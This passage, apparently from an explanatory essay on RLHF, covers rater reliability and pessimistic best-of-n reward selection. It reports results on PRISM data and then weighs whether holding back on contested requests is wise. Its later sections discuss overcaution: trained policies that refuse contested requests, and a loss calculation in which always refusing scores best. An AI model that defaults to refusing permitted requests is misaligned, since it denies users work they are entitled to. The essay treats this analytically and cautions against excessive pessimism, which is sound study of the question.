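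Liu, Lu and Sun then derive a confidence interval for each reward that allows for uncertainty about the raters' reliability. Their pessimistic best-of-n rule selects the response with the highest lower bound,

estimated reward − q · √(φᵀS²φ / n),

where φ is the response's embedding, S² describes the uncertainty in the reward weights, n is the number of training comparisons and q sets the confidence level. The subtracted amount shrinks as n grows, so it is a penalty on model uncertainty.

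The training data for the model were 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Estimated reliability was higher for people aged 55 to 64 and for those somewhat familiar with language models than for the baseline groups. The test of the pessimistic rule used 128 generated answers to each of 805 prompts, with a separate reward model as the judge.

| Candidates per prompt | Ordinary best-of-n | Pessimistic best-of-n | Gain |
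|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 | 0.7% |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 | 1.7% |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 | 2.1% |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 | 1.1% |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 | 2.2% |

Across all 20 comparisons, which include three other versions of best-of-n, pessimism raised the score in 17, mostly by small amounts. Scores still declined at larger n, falling by about 17% in both columns between 40 and 128 candidates. Both rules used the same reward model, so the comparison tests the lower bound and does not show whether estimating reliability helped.

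The larger difficulty is that the method assumes one true reward for everybody. Raters who read a rule differently can therefore look unreliable, as they can in RGPO, which also estimates reliability. Here the model infers reliability from traits such as age, religion and education, so it can rate a whole group as less reliable. The method suits disagreements caused by mistakes or uneven expertise, ideally with reliability checked against questions that have known answers. In a dispute over values, it could give a minority less influence because it is a minority.

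### The case for holding back

Defenders of penalties can reply that ordinary training also favors one side, though unintentionally. When raters vote six to four for a full answer, the trained model gives one 98% of the time, although nobody decided that the majority was right. They argue that optimizing less is safer while the standard is unsettled.

Suppose most raters favor the full answer, and there is a 60% chance that the drafters will eventually side with them. A policy that gives the full answer 98% of the time will then be wrong in about 40% of cases, while one that gives it half the time will be wrong in 50%. Holding back therefore does worse if the two errors are equally bad, and can do better only if wrongly giving the full answer is the more serious error.

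If a wrong full answer is instead three times as bad as a wrong refusal, the expected loss is 1.19 for the trained policy, 0.90 for the even one and 0.60 for a policy that always refuses. The even policy now does better than the trained one, but always refusing does better still. In a single decision with fixed losses, the expected loss is linear in the share of full answers, so no mixture does better than both always answering fully and always refusing.

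Holding back on contested requests is therefore justified only if it has a further advantage, most plausibly that the developer expects to learn more. If the drafters will rule on the request soon, a policy that gives each response about half the time is easier to move either way than one that has almost stopped giving one of them, and it keeps producing both for raters to compare. Holding back may also help if harm grows faster than the number of errors, as when many users act on the same wrong advice at once.

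If the reference policy already refuses contested requests nine times in ten, staying near it favors refusal, even if nobody intended that. Even where caution is justified, it can go too far. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* warns that excessive pessimism undervalues good policies and excludes them from training.

The case for penalizing contested requests is strongest when raters disagree because a rule is unclear and someone will clarify it, provided the reference policy behaves tolerably in the meantime. The developer can then treat the penalty as temporary, send the affected requests to the rule's drafters, and remove the penalty once raters have labeled those requests under the revised rule. The case is weak when the disagreement comes from slips or gaps in expertise, which better labeling can fix directly. When raters have lasting differences in values, new facts may never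 settle the disagreement, so the developer eventually has to choose a behavior or find a response that both sides accept.
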